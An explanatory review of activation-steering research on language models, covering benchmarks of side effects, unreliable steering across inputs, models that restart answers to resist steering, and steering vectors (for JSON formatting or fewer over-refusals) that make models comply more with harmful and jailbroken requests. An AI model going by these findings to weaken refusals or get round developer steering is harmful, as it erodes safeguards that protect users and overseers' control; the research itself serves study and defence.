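AxBench's three scores don't measure whether a steered model got worse at mathematics or started refusing harmless requests. Yang's group built a broader benchmark, SteerScope, and used it to test 23 methods on the same two models. Nineteen were steering methods, and the other four were two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning. For training data, a language model wrote 72 pairs of answers for each of 500 concepts, with the concept in only one answer of each pair.

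SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures the target effect, and three measure how well the result carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data. The remaining eleven cover side effects: relevance, fluency, MMLU, language understanding, easy mathematics problems, checkable formatting instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. For each of these, the researchers divide the loss by the range of the score:

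dⱼ = (score without intervention − score with it) / range

The sign flips for scores where lower is better. The composite side effect is the average of these eleven losses. A composite of 0.10 means the scores worsened by an average of 10% of their range. This average can hide a severe failure. If fluency dropped from 2 to 0 and nothing else changed, the composite would be only 1/11, or about 0.09. Repetitive writing also cannot lower five of the eleven scores, because they come from the probabilities of fixed answer options.

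A-PSR, a method from *Steer Like the LLM*, had the best overall AxBench score of the steering methods. It learns a direction and an input-dependent strength at every layer. On the 9-billion-parameter model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with a composite side effect of 0.12. In a separate test with English instructions, A-PSR improved the overall AxBench score by 1.18, more than the 1.03 from prompting.

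A-PSR does worse on the broader metrics. In the same English test, it lowered relevance by 0.20 points and fluency by 0.10, while prompting lowered each by 0.04. On these 2-point scales, A-PSR's losses are 10% and 5%. Its average loss over all eleven metrics was 12%, so if the two sets of prompts are comparable, the nine metrics that AxBench leaves out worsened by roughly 13% on average and account for most of the total loss.

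A-PSR did have a larger target effect than the first prompt. A blunter prompt, which told the model to mention the concept even where it made no sense, raised the concept score slightly more than A-PSR did (1.45 against 1.41), but it lowered relevance by 0.51 points, compared with 0.20 for A-PSR. A developer who wants a concept in nearly every answer might reasonably prefer A-PSR.

The main result hardly depends on weighting the eleven metrics equally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method had both a larger target effect and a smaller composite than the standard prompt. With evenly spread random weights, more than 99.8% of draws on each model produced no such method. When the weights were concentrated on a few metrics, the figure fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. So a developer who cares about only one or two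 kinds of side effect has a better chance of finding a steering method that beats prompting.

Across all metrics, stronger steering generally brought larger side effects, and methods that learned from example answers had better trade-offs than those that subtracted averages or used SAE features. But learning requires data. With 24 training examples per concept, LoRA improved the overall AxBench score on the larger model by only 0.09, while subtracting averages improved it by 0.21. In the English test, with all 144 examples for both methods, LoRA improved it by 0.69 and subtraction by 0.35.

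At low strengths, certain steering methods raised the smaller model's MMLU accuracy. Reversing the steering direction eliminated the gains or turned them into losses, so the gains did not come from small disturbances in general. Some concepts may overlap with something useful for answering exam questions.

### A change of language

The training data were in English, so Yang's group also gave the models the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows how much scores changed from the unmodified model's in the same language, in points out of 2. In each cell, the first number is for English and the second is the average for the other four languages. "Steering" here means a vector made by subtracting one average from another.

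| Model | Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Steering | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |
| Gemma-2-2B | LoRA | 1.08 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Steering | 0.46 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.67 | 0.14 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | LoRA | 0.82 → 0.99 | 0.19 → 0.51 | 0.11 → 0.15 |
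| Gemma-2-9B | Prompting | 1.08 → 1.08 | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.04 → 0.03 |

The target concept still appeared in Korean with all three methods, but relevance fell more than in English. On the smaller model, steering reduced relevance and fluency by more than twice as much as in English, for the same gain. A developer who tested fully only in English and checked Korean output only for the concept would miss this. LoRA had a similar problem on the larger model, where its loss of relevance rose from 0.19 in English to 0.51 in Korean.

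### How far the comparison reaches

Both models in SteerScope date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so its figures may not apply to the strongest models of 2026. Full fine-tuning covered only 20 concepts because it takes so much compute, which makes its results the least certain in the comparison. Most of the steering methods acted at layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model but less than halfway through the larger one. Differences between the two models may partly reflect how deep in the model the steering was applied.

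A single judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers for concept, relevance and fluency. Wu's group had previously compared this judge with five people who each rated 30 answers. Its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, and theirs correlated with one another at 0.57. The judge is about as reliable as one human rater, which is good enough for averages over hundreds of concepts but not for individual answers.

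The task also favors certain methods. Developers rarely want a model to mention a concept such as baseball in every answer, and even the standard prompt asked for the concept where it seemed out of context, so the task almost requires some loss of relevance. SteerScope also tests only adding a concept. Macocco and colleagues found that prompting and LoRA were better than steering at adding concepts but worse at removing toxic language, so prompting's lead may not hold when a developer wants to suppress something.

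### Methods designed to limit the damage

Several newer methods aim to keep the text coherent by intervening less often or less violently. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to hide its mistakes or to dismiss people in distress. They then steered it back toward honesty or compassion. For each token, they measured how far the activation extends along the steering direction (ρ), and a classifier supplied a boundary m between good and bad behavior. Their mirror method changes only activations below the boundary:

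h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v, if ρ < m

Here v has length 1. With m = 2 and α = 1, a token at 1 moves to 3, a token at 1.9 moves to 2.1, and a token at 2.5 doesn't move. A second method moves every token below the boundary to the same target value. Both resemble the gated steering of Hsu's group, except that a classifier and a fixed rule determine the strength.

On single answers, the mirror method's benefit was modest. Ordinary steering raised compassion from 25 to 78 out of 100, with coherence at 87. The mirror method raised compassion only to 71 but kept coherence at 95. For honesty, ordinary steering raised the score from 24 to 75 and the mirror method raised it to 62, both with coherence at 89. The researchers had looked for settings that kept at least 90% of normal coherence, so the high coherence is partly a result of that selection. Replacing the malicious prompt with an honest one gave 93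 for honesty and 95 for coherence, better than any steering method.

The mirror method had a clearer advantage on other tests. Ordinary steering, even at its best settings, lowered scores on MMLU and two benchmarks of general helpfulness, while the mirror method preserved them best. The target-value method did nearly as well, but it reduced Llama's abilities when used to steer the model toward honesty. Llama's activations on neutral questions fell near or below the boundary, so the method changed activations that needed no correction.

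Herbster's group also ran conversations of up to ten turns. Responses under ordinary steering repeated sentences and phrases from earlier turns most often, and in the compassion conversations they became less coherent over time. Responses under the mirror method repeated earlier text least and stayed coherent throughout. AxBench and SteerScope grade fluency on single answers of at most 128 tokens, so they may underestimate how much ordinary steering degrades a long conversation.

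Other designs try to keep the activation more natural. *A Coin Flip Per Token* restores the activation's original length after steering and limits how far it can move along the steering direction. Removing these safeguards consistently worsened results in tests on toxicity, fear and sadness. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) changes the model's architecture so that later layers keep only the most active parts of a signal and can discard unnatural remnants of steering. With this change, fluency fell more slowly as steering strength increased, but a developer would have to train such a model from scratch.

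The most recent papers claim better results for steering but measure few of its side effects. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports higher concept scores on AxBench than any competing method reached at any level of fluency. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), SAE-based steering beat prompting on most of seven types of question that a model had to ask, and for most types quality stayed high until the steering became strong. The first paper measures side effects mainly by fluency and adherence to the prompt, and the second by a combined score for fluency and format. A-PSR also beat prompting on a similarly short list of measures, before SteerScope added mathematics, bias and refusals. SteerScope's comparison of 23 methods included neither of the newer ones, so their advantage over prompting hasn't been tested as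 broadly.

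## Why does the same steering vector work on some inputs and fail on others?

AxBench and SteerScope report averages over hundreds of concepts, which can hide inputs where steering has no effect or the opposite of the intended one. In the multiple-choice tests that researchers have studied most closely, steering pushes the model's answer in the wrong direction on about one input in three. The rate depends heavily on the behavior, and rewording the examples used to build the vector does little to lower it.

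### Steerability of a single input

To measure the effect on one input, researchers mostly use questions with two possible answers, only one of which shows the target behavior. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, take the difference between the two answers' logits as the model's leaning:

m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋)

Tan's group compute m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line to the results. The slope is the input's steerability. For example, if m is −1 at strength −1, 0.5 at strength 0 and 2 at strength 1, the slope is 1.5. A negative slope means steering makes the wanted answer less likely, and they call such an input anti-steerable.

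Suppose a developer steers a model on ten questions at strength 1, and m changes by these amounts:

+3.0, +2.5, +2.0, +2.0, +1.5, +1.0, +0.5, −0.5, −1.0, −1.0

The average shift is +1.0, and a shift of that size multiplies the odds of the wanted answer by about 2.7. A vector that moved all ten questions by exactly +1.0 would have the same average, but this one pushes three of them the wrong way. The model may still give the wanted answer to those three anti-steerable questions if it strongly favored that answer before steering, so the failure is not always visible in its answers.

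### Where the finding comes from

Tan and colleagues were the first to analyze this variation input by input. They built averaged-difference vectors, as in contrastive activation addition, for 40 datasets and two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Most datasets contain 1,000 questions that a language model wrote to test for one trait, such as narcissism, a wish for power or a preference for quick rewards. Steerability varied widely within every dataset. Some inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector pushed the model away from the intended behavior, and in several datasets this happened for almost half of the inputs.

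Part of the cause is a trivial bias toward certain answer labels. The researchers had balanced the training examples so that the wanted answer was A as often as B, which should have canceled the letters out of the vector, but steering still worked better toward one letter than the other. It favored B in a dataset about accepting a neutral change of goals, and A in a dataset about knowing that one is a language model. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering usually worked better toward "Yes". These preferences explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets and little in others.

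An ordinary bias toward A raises m by a similar amount whether or not the model is steered, so a developer can subtract it. The bias that Tan's group found is in the slope, so subtracting a fixed amount from the scores doesn't remove it. Written answers don't involve choosing a letter, so this bias may matter less outside multiple-choice tests. But it shows that a vector can pick up features of the test format along with the behavior.

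Tan and colleagues also tested whether vectors still worked when the prompt changed. They added a sentence to the system prompt or the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the behavior, for instance by telling the model that humans were watching it. Steerability under the normal and changed prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. So behaviors that were easy to steer mostly stayed easy, although the effect was weaker on average, particularly in Qwen. (In SteerScope, by comparison, concepts carried over to new languages at a cost in relevance.)

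Steering vectors transferred somewhat better between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. This is inconvenient because developers often want steering to produce behavior the model does not normally show.

### Differences that point different ways

The two models differ in size, architecture and training data, yet their steerability scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 across datasets. If the same behaviors are hard to steer in different models, the cause may lie in how models represent those behaviors. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) examined this in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets. Steering moved the model's behavior the wrong way on about a third of all inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun's longer master's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability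 of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), relates these shares to the geometry of the activations.

Braun measures how well the difference Δᵢ from each pair of examples agrees with the average of them all, the steering vector v, by the cosine of the angle between the two:

cos θᵢ = Δᵢ·v / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

If two differences are both (3, 0), their mean is also (3, 0) and both cosines are 1. If they are (3, 0) and (0, 3), the mean is (1.5, 1.5), both cosines are 0.71, and the mean is only 2.1 long. Disagreement shortens the vector, because

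‖v‖ = mean(‖Δᵢ‖ cos θᵢ)

The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. Since the differences within a dataset had fairly similar lengths, the cosine between a typical difference and the steering vector must have been about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable. Even for a behavior that steers well, the difference for a typical example points about 60 degrees away from the steering vector.

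Braun's other predictor is how well the vector separates the two classes. Projecting every activation onto the line between the class averages gives one number per example, and the separation is

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

Suppose the two classes have averages of 1 and −1, and each has a standard deviation of 0.5. Then d′ is 4, and if both classes are normally distributed, about 2% of examples fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, d′ is 1 and about 31% fall on the wrong side. When the classes overlap this much, adding the same vector to every input cannot reliably move inputs from one class to the other.

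Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and clearer separation were each associated with larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. The correlations were statistically significant, but with 36 datasets a rank correlation of about 0.33 is enough for significance, so this doesn't show that geometry explains most of the variation. Geometry also leaves many individual failures unexplained. In the six most steerable datasets, 9.5% to 22.5% of inputs still moved the wrong way, depending on how Braun wrote the training prompts.

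Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with an added instruction or five worked examples. Vectors for the same behavior often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but they worked about equally well. With every kind of prompt, steering moved 29% to 43% of inputs the wrong way. Adding instructions and worked examples made the individual activation differences agree much more closely but didn't make steering more reliable, perhaps because some of the agreement came from the shared text. Agreement therefore seems useful for comparing behaviors but is probably a poor guide for choosing how to build a vector.

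These results count against the idea that each behavior has one direction in the model. Two nearly perpendicular vectors can't both be that direction, though each could contain part of it. Braun concludes that some behaviors need a more flexible intervention than a constant vector. The gated steering from Hsu's group is one candidate because it can reverse the steering on some inputs, but it still uses a single direction. Braun also acknowledges that the evidence is correlational, and that scattered differences and unreliable steering may have a common cause.

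### Directions that detect a behavior and reverse it

Steering may fail even when the two classes of text are well separated, because a direction that distinguishes them doesn't necessarily cause the model to produce one of them. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) warns that directions which distinguish a behavior very well may induce its opposite when used for steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no correlation between the distance separating the two classes and steering success. That doesn't directly contradict Braun, since d′ also accounts for the spread within each class.

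*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that on three of four tasks, the averaged-difference vector had the wrong sign in most layers. It attributes this to a few "sharp" directions in which small changes to a steering vector abruptly change the model's behavior, while small changes in most other directions matter little. When the researchers kept only the part of the vector that lay along the sharpest directions, steering reversed the behavior in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer, and 53% to 100% of inputs moved the wrong way. Removing that part leaves the vector's length and direction almost unchanged. If this explanation is right, a constant vector may be adequate for some behaviors that Braun would consider too complex for one, provided that the developer removes a small harmful component.

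Steering harder is a worse remedy. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering failed on about a quarter of prompts at standard strengths. A multiplier of 8 shifted the logits on almost all of them, but the model's text often became incoherent or went off topic.

### One strength for every situation

A developer who deploys a steering vector has to choose a strength in advance and can't adjust it whenever a user phrases something unusually. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, test steering under this constraint. They choose each method's strength on separate calibration data, keep it fixed and then apply three pass-or-fail tests, which they call gates:

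- Control: steering must reach a high enough score on ordinary questions, improve clearly on the unsteered model and act consistently across inputs.
- Utility: the model must keep its scores on general benchmarks such as MMLU.
- Robustness: the effect must survive changes to the prompt, such as a role-play introduction, a different template or a question encoded in Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols.

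Robustness here is the average probability of the target answer under the changed prompt, divided by its probability under the ordinary one. Whether a method passes depends on its worst result.

For refusal, two methods were tested on four models: averaged-difference steering and the inference-time intervention of Li's group. All eight combinations failed the control gate. Some had an effect but still failed, because the gate requires level, improvement and consistency together. For example, averaged-difference steering raised the probability of the target answer in Llama-2-7B-Chat from 65% to 77%. Averaged-difference steering passed the utility gate on all four models, while inference-time intervention failed it on all four. Only averaged-difference steering on Gemma-7B passed the robustness gate.

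That single pass is weak evidence about Gemma. With Base64, the probability of the target answer dropped to between 46% and 51% in all eight combinations, about what guessing between two answers would give. Gemma's probability started at only 58%, so it had the least room to fall. The ratio also compares the steered model only with itself. Small models may be unable to read an encoded question, in which case they would fail with or without steering.

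The milder changes, role-play introductions and new templates, are more informative about everyday use. They shifted the probability of the target answer by −5 to +13 percentage points for refusal and by −15 to +2 points for hallucination. The 15-point drop occurred in Llama-2-7B-Chat and canceled more than half of the gain from steering.

### Models that start over

A steered model can correct itself partway through a long answer, which it can't do in a multiple-choice test, where steering succeeds or fails at a single token. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five Llama and Gemma models with SAE features unrelated to the question. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it toward body positions. The model began describing standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it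 had made a mistake, and started again with an explanation of probability. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The steering was still active during the second attempt, which included a stray reference to a law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and the restart improved the answer in 3.8% of all responses. In the four smaller models, restarts improved the answer in less than 1% of responses. None of the 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart. The large model differs from the others in more than size, so the comparison doesn't establish that larger models resist steering more. The count also excludes cases where a model returned to the topic without saying so.

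Reading off-topic text that appears to be its own is enough to make a model restart its answer, so the restarts are not evidence that it can detect steering itself. McKenzie's group tested this by giving the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered responses to the same model as a prefill, with steering switched off. The model had no altered activations to detect, but it restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. Its restarts also improved the answer about 95% of the time, against about 50% under steering, which shows that active steering makes recovery harder.

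A harder question is how the model stays on topic after a restart, while the steering continues to push it away. On-topic text might simply lead to more on-topic text. The researchers took 447 responses in which the model had recovered and compared three conditions, all under steering:

| Text before the part that the judge scored | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text written without steering | 30.4 |
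| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

Ordinary on-topic text accounts for a little under half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of the correction may be especially helpful context, or that restarting may activate internal mechanisms that resist the steering. Switching off 26 SAE features that respond differently to matched and mismatched answers lowered the rate of improved restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features didn't lower it, which supports an internal contribution. But selection probably inflates the last score in the table. McKenzie and colleagues counted a case as resistance only if the second attempt was better than the first, so the 447 restarts were successes by definition, whereas the continuations of supplied text were not chosen for quality.

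A prompt can make resistance much more common. When the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the share of responses in which it restarted and improved its answer rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. A developer who steers a model and also tells it to stay on topic in the system prompt might therefore weaken the steering by accident. Without such a prompt, resistance is too rare to explain why steering fails on a third of inputs in multiple-choice tests.

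### Can failures be predicted?

Predicting whether steering will work is most successful for whole concepts. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the model ended there. Billa measures how often the correct next token already has the highest score at each layer, which requires no training or steering. Across 24 simple concepts and five models, the rate at the best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect that steering achieved. The correct continent had the highest score about 70% of the time at the best layer, and steering raised the probability of a chosen continent by 77 percentage points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For concepts about odd and even numbers, the rate was below 5%, and steering typically changed the probability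 by less than one percentage point.

Counts from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted steering in the larger Llama model almost as well, which fits Tan's finding that steerability depends mostly on the behavior. But all of these concepts have one-token answers, and Billa had to give them the same number of possible answers and consistent prompt formats. Across five kinds of task that were more varied, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

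In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) predict whether steering will work on an individual input from the first few tokens of the steered answer. They generated 1.4 million answers with three small models, 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. A judge model classified each answer as lacking the concept, successful, or no longer a coherent response to the prompt. Only 11% to 23% were successful, depending on the model and the type of vector. The rate was low partly because many of the strengths were unsuitable. Success depended more on the concept than on the prompt. Surface features such as emojis or capital letters were the hardest to produce, and *What Can We Actually Steer?* likewise found that steering often failed at formatting rules.

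Fan's group let the steered model write up to six tokens, ran the same tokens through the unsteered model and compared the activations. From this comparison, a small classifier predicted whether the full answer would succeed, lack the concept or be incoherent. For averaged-difference vectors, it scored about 0.8 on new prompts for familiar concepts and about 0.7 on unfamiliar concepts, where 1 is perfect and the three outcomes count equally. Most of the useful information came from the first two tokens. The classifier correctly identified 87% to 93% of the incoherent answers but misclassified 20% to 37% of the successes as lacking the concept.

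A developer can use these predictions to choose a strength for each input. Fan and colleagues tried up to 20 strengths in the order the classifier recommended, and reached about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens. But the classifier works only after the model has begun a steered answer, and it doesn't distinguish inputs that steering pushes the wrong way from those it leaves unchanged, since both produce answers without the concept. For two-answer questions, a developer can find the inputs pushed the wrong way by comparing the model's logits with and without the vector, but no comparably simple check exists for open-ended answers.

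## Which other behaviors change when one behavior is steered?

Even when a steering vector works as intended, it usually changes other behaviors too. In the broadest measurement so far, steering a model toward one behavior significantly changed about 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. Many of these changes are harmless, such as longer answers or more examples. But some vectors built for harmless purposes also make a model more likely to follow dangerous requests.

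### Overlapping directions

The usual explanation for entanglement is that the directions for different behaviors overlap. Suppose that v is a direction for cheerfulness and w is a direction for agreeing with the user. Both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3. Steering along v with strength α also changes the activation's position along w:

(h + αv)·w = h·w + α(v·w) = h·w + 0.3α

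At a strength of 10, steering moves the activation 10 units along the cheerfulness direction v and 3 units along the agreement direction w. The developer could first subtract the shared part and steer with v − 0.3w, which is at right angles to w and keeps 95% of v's length.

Some overlap between directions is probably unavoidable. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and models seem to represent many more concepts than that. But two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so 0.3 is far more than chance would produce. Later layers can amplify a shift along w, cancel it or be unaffected by it, so the shift doesn't guarantee that the model will agree more, and researchers have to measure the side effects.

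### Side effects across safety tests

Siu and colleagues measured how steering one safety-related behavior changes other behaviors. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B toward one aim at a time: fewer hallucinations, less social bias or more compliance with harmful requests. They tested each steered model on 17 datasets in seven areas. Besides the three steered areas, the datasets covered reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgment, and social behaviors such as flattering users or prolonging a conversation needlessly. Of the five steering methods they compared, three add a direction to the model's activations and two remove one.

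Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviors and moral and political judgment changed most, and social-behavior scores worsened by up to 76%. The group also divided each method's target effect by its entanglement. For bias, this ratio was above 1 in 13 of 15 combinations of method and model, although the target effects were small. For hallucination, it was above 1 in only two, so steering usually disturbed other safety scores more than it reduced hallucination.

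Side effects are hard to predict from the target behavior alone. When the researchers steered models to stop contradicting a supplied text, Gemma's answers moved to the political left and Llama's to the right. Side effects also depend on the steering method. Two methods made Llama invent fewer facts, but contrastive activation addition also made it contradict supplied texts more often. The other method, which steers along the direction in which activations vary most, made it do so less often.

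By default, Siu's group rejected any steering direction that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried conditional steering, which applies the vector only to prompts that resemble the target. This usually gave a better trade-off for hallucination and harmful requests but did poorly for bias, probably because the bias prompts so closely resembled ordinary ones that steering switched on too often. Conditional steering didn't eliminate entanglement either. In Llama, steering against contradictions still made the model more biased, worse at moral judgments and partly willing to follow harmful requests.

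A good score on the target behavior can hide a side effect. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares the effects of steering models away from social bias before and after fine-tuning. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. Aggregate scores hid this difference. One unconfirmed explanation is that fine-tuning makes activations for different behaviors point in more similar directions.

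### A map of 67 behaviors

In August 2026, Ong and colleagues published a much wider study, covering 67 behaviors in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviors range from empathy and thoroughness to recognizing harmful intent. The researchers steered each model toward one behavior at a time on 96 prompts and measured how fast the score for every other behavior rose or fell with steering strength. The results form a matrix with a row for each steered behavior and a column for each measured one. Filling it took about 128,000 answers per model. Between 47 and 52 of the steering vectors reliably changed the behavior they targeted, and the researchers treated only those as usable.

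Steering one behavior significantly changed the other in between a third and a half of the tested pairs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward initiative changed 36 other behaviors, while steering toward recognizing harmful intent changed nine. The largest side effect in that model came from a vector for explaining policies clearly, which raised the initiative score by 1.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

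A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. It runs from short, punchy answers to ones that show initiative, give examples and explain things step by step. A vector that pushes a model toward one end therefore tends to change all of these traits together. The length of the answers explains at most 19% of the variation, so the pattern doesn't come only from judges preferring longer text. About half of the significant side effects remain largely intact when this pattern is removed. In the two Gemma models, most of the effects on safety behaviors fall outside the pattern.

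### Why similar vectors can have different effects

Overlap doesn't fully explain side effects, because many aren't mutual. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so if v and w have a cosine of 0.3, steering toward either behavior should promote the other. But Ong and colleagues found that among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Nearly all of these reversals also appeared when the researchers split the prompts into random halves.

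These reversals are possible because the direction that produces a behavior can differ from the direction that reveals it in later activations. Suppose the steering vectors for thoroughness and for disclosing uncertainty are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the directions that reveal them are (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1). Steering toward thoroughness changes the reading for disclosure by

(1, 0)·(0.5, 1) = 0.5

Steering toward disclosure changes the reading for thoroughness by

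(0, 1)·(1, −0.5) = −0.5

The two steering vectors have a cosine of 0, which would suggest no side effects. In Ong's data, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects for behaviors left out of the fit. The best of several refined versions of the measure explained 23%, and which version was best differed between models.

Ong's group built a forecast on this distinction. The predicted effect of steering toward behavior i on behavior j is

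(Wvᵢ)·rⱼ

The matrix W estimates how a change in the steered layer's activations will look four or five layers later. The vector rⱼ comes from a linear probe, a simple model that predicts the judge's score for behavior j from those later activations. Both come from at most about 2,000 unsteered answers per model. The table shows how well several forecasts ranked the side effects of a held-out behavior, with 1 being a perfect ranking.

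| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine, corrected for correlated activations | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Full forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Side effects of the most similar behavior already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The full forecast ranks side effects better than cosine similarity does, but it is far from precise. The method in the last row does better still, but it requires a matrix of measured side effects. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviors that the probes could reliably detect.

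Among the tenth of side effects that the forecast ranked as largest, it correctly predicted whether the behavior would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time, but that is a weak baseline. Plain cosine similarity was right on 66% to 75% of its own largest predictions, and the difference between it and the forecast was within the margin of error for every model.

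The size of a side effect depends more on which behavior is measured than on which is steered, because some behaviors are easy to disturb. When the researchers ranked behaviors by their average response to all the other steering vectors, two or three of the top five were among the most strongly affected. The forecast got one or two right, so it is most useful for deciding what to test before deployment and can't replace the tests.

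### Weaker refusals from harmless aims

The side effect with the most obvious safety consequences is a weaker tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers sometimes remove refusals on purpose, but steering can also weaken them by accident. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied a reasonable aim that comes close to this danger: making models less likely to refuse harmless requests that sound suspicious, such as how to build a realistic prop knife for a play. They tested five steering methods on four models and checked for side effects in three ways:

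- General specificity: the model should stay fluent and keep its scores on tests such as MMLU.
- Control specificity: it should still refuse harmful requests that a user makes directly.
- Robust specificity: it should also refuse them when they come with a jailbreak, text written to get around a model's refusals.

For the last check, they combined 25 jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests. Each cell in the table gives the score without steering, followed by the range of changes in percentage points across the five methods.

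| Model | Answers to harmless but suspicious requests | Safe responses to direct harmful requests | Safe responses to harmful requests with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84%, +4 to +10 | 97%, −10 to +1 | 55%, −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84%, +4 to +10 | 88%, −3 to +5 | 60%, −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68%, +16 to +32 | 95%, −8 to +1 | 92%, −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63%, +9 to +18 | 92%, +4 | 60%, −16 to −10 |

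Steering mostly preserved general abilities, although one method cut Qwen's MMLU accuracy by 29 points. In most cases, the steered models also still refused harmful requests made directly. But they became less robust to jailbreaks in all 20 combinations of model and method. A developer who tested only general abilities and direct requests would often conclude that steering was safe.

These losses occurred even though the researchers had tried to prevent them. The training data included harmful requests paired with refusals, and one method removed the overlap between the steering vector and a direction for genuine refusals. Goyal and Daumé found that jailbreaks moved Qwen's activations for harmful requests close to those for harmless ones. A vector that makes the model answer requests in that region will also make it answer the jailbroken ones.

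Goyal and Daumé found the same problem when they steered models to rely on a supplied text that contradicted what they had learned in training. The models still answered questions well without a text, but irrelevant or misleading texts caused them to make mistakes more often. As with refusals, steering worked on ordinary inputs but failed on inputs designed to resemble them.

### Formatting vectors and random vectors

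Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering Externalities* that a vector for formatting answers as JSON also weakened refusals of harmful requests, even though formatting, unlike reducing unnecessary refusals, is unrelated to refusal. They built this vector and another for compliance using only harmless instructions, and tested three older models on 400 harmful requests without jailbreaks.

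| Model | Harmful compliance without steering | With the JSON vector | With the compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 11.5% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.0% | 20.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.2% | 15.5% | 25.5% |

The benefits were modest by comparison. In Llama-3, for example, the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from 63% to 69%, and the compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero. An automated jailbreak also succeeded more often against every steered model, though it already succeeded at least 71% of the time without steering.

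Xiong's group trace the effect to the first few words of the answer. A refusal usually starts with an apology or a statement that the model can't help, and once the model has written those words, it tends to go on refusing. Steering changed the model's predictions most at these early tokens. A JSON vector makes the model more likely to open with a bracket than with an apology, and a refusal is less likely after a bracket. This explanation is plausible, but the main comparison is with unsteered models, so it doesn't show how much a written request for JSON would weaken refusals. The researchers also report early success with adding harmful prompts to the data used to build the vector, though Goyal and Daumé's results suggest that this may not be enough against jailbreaks.

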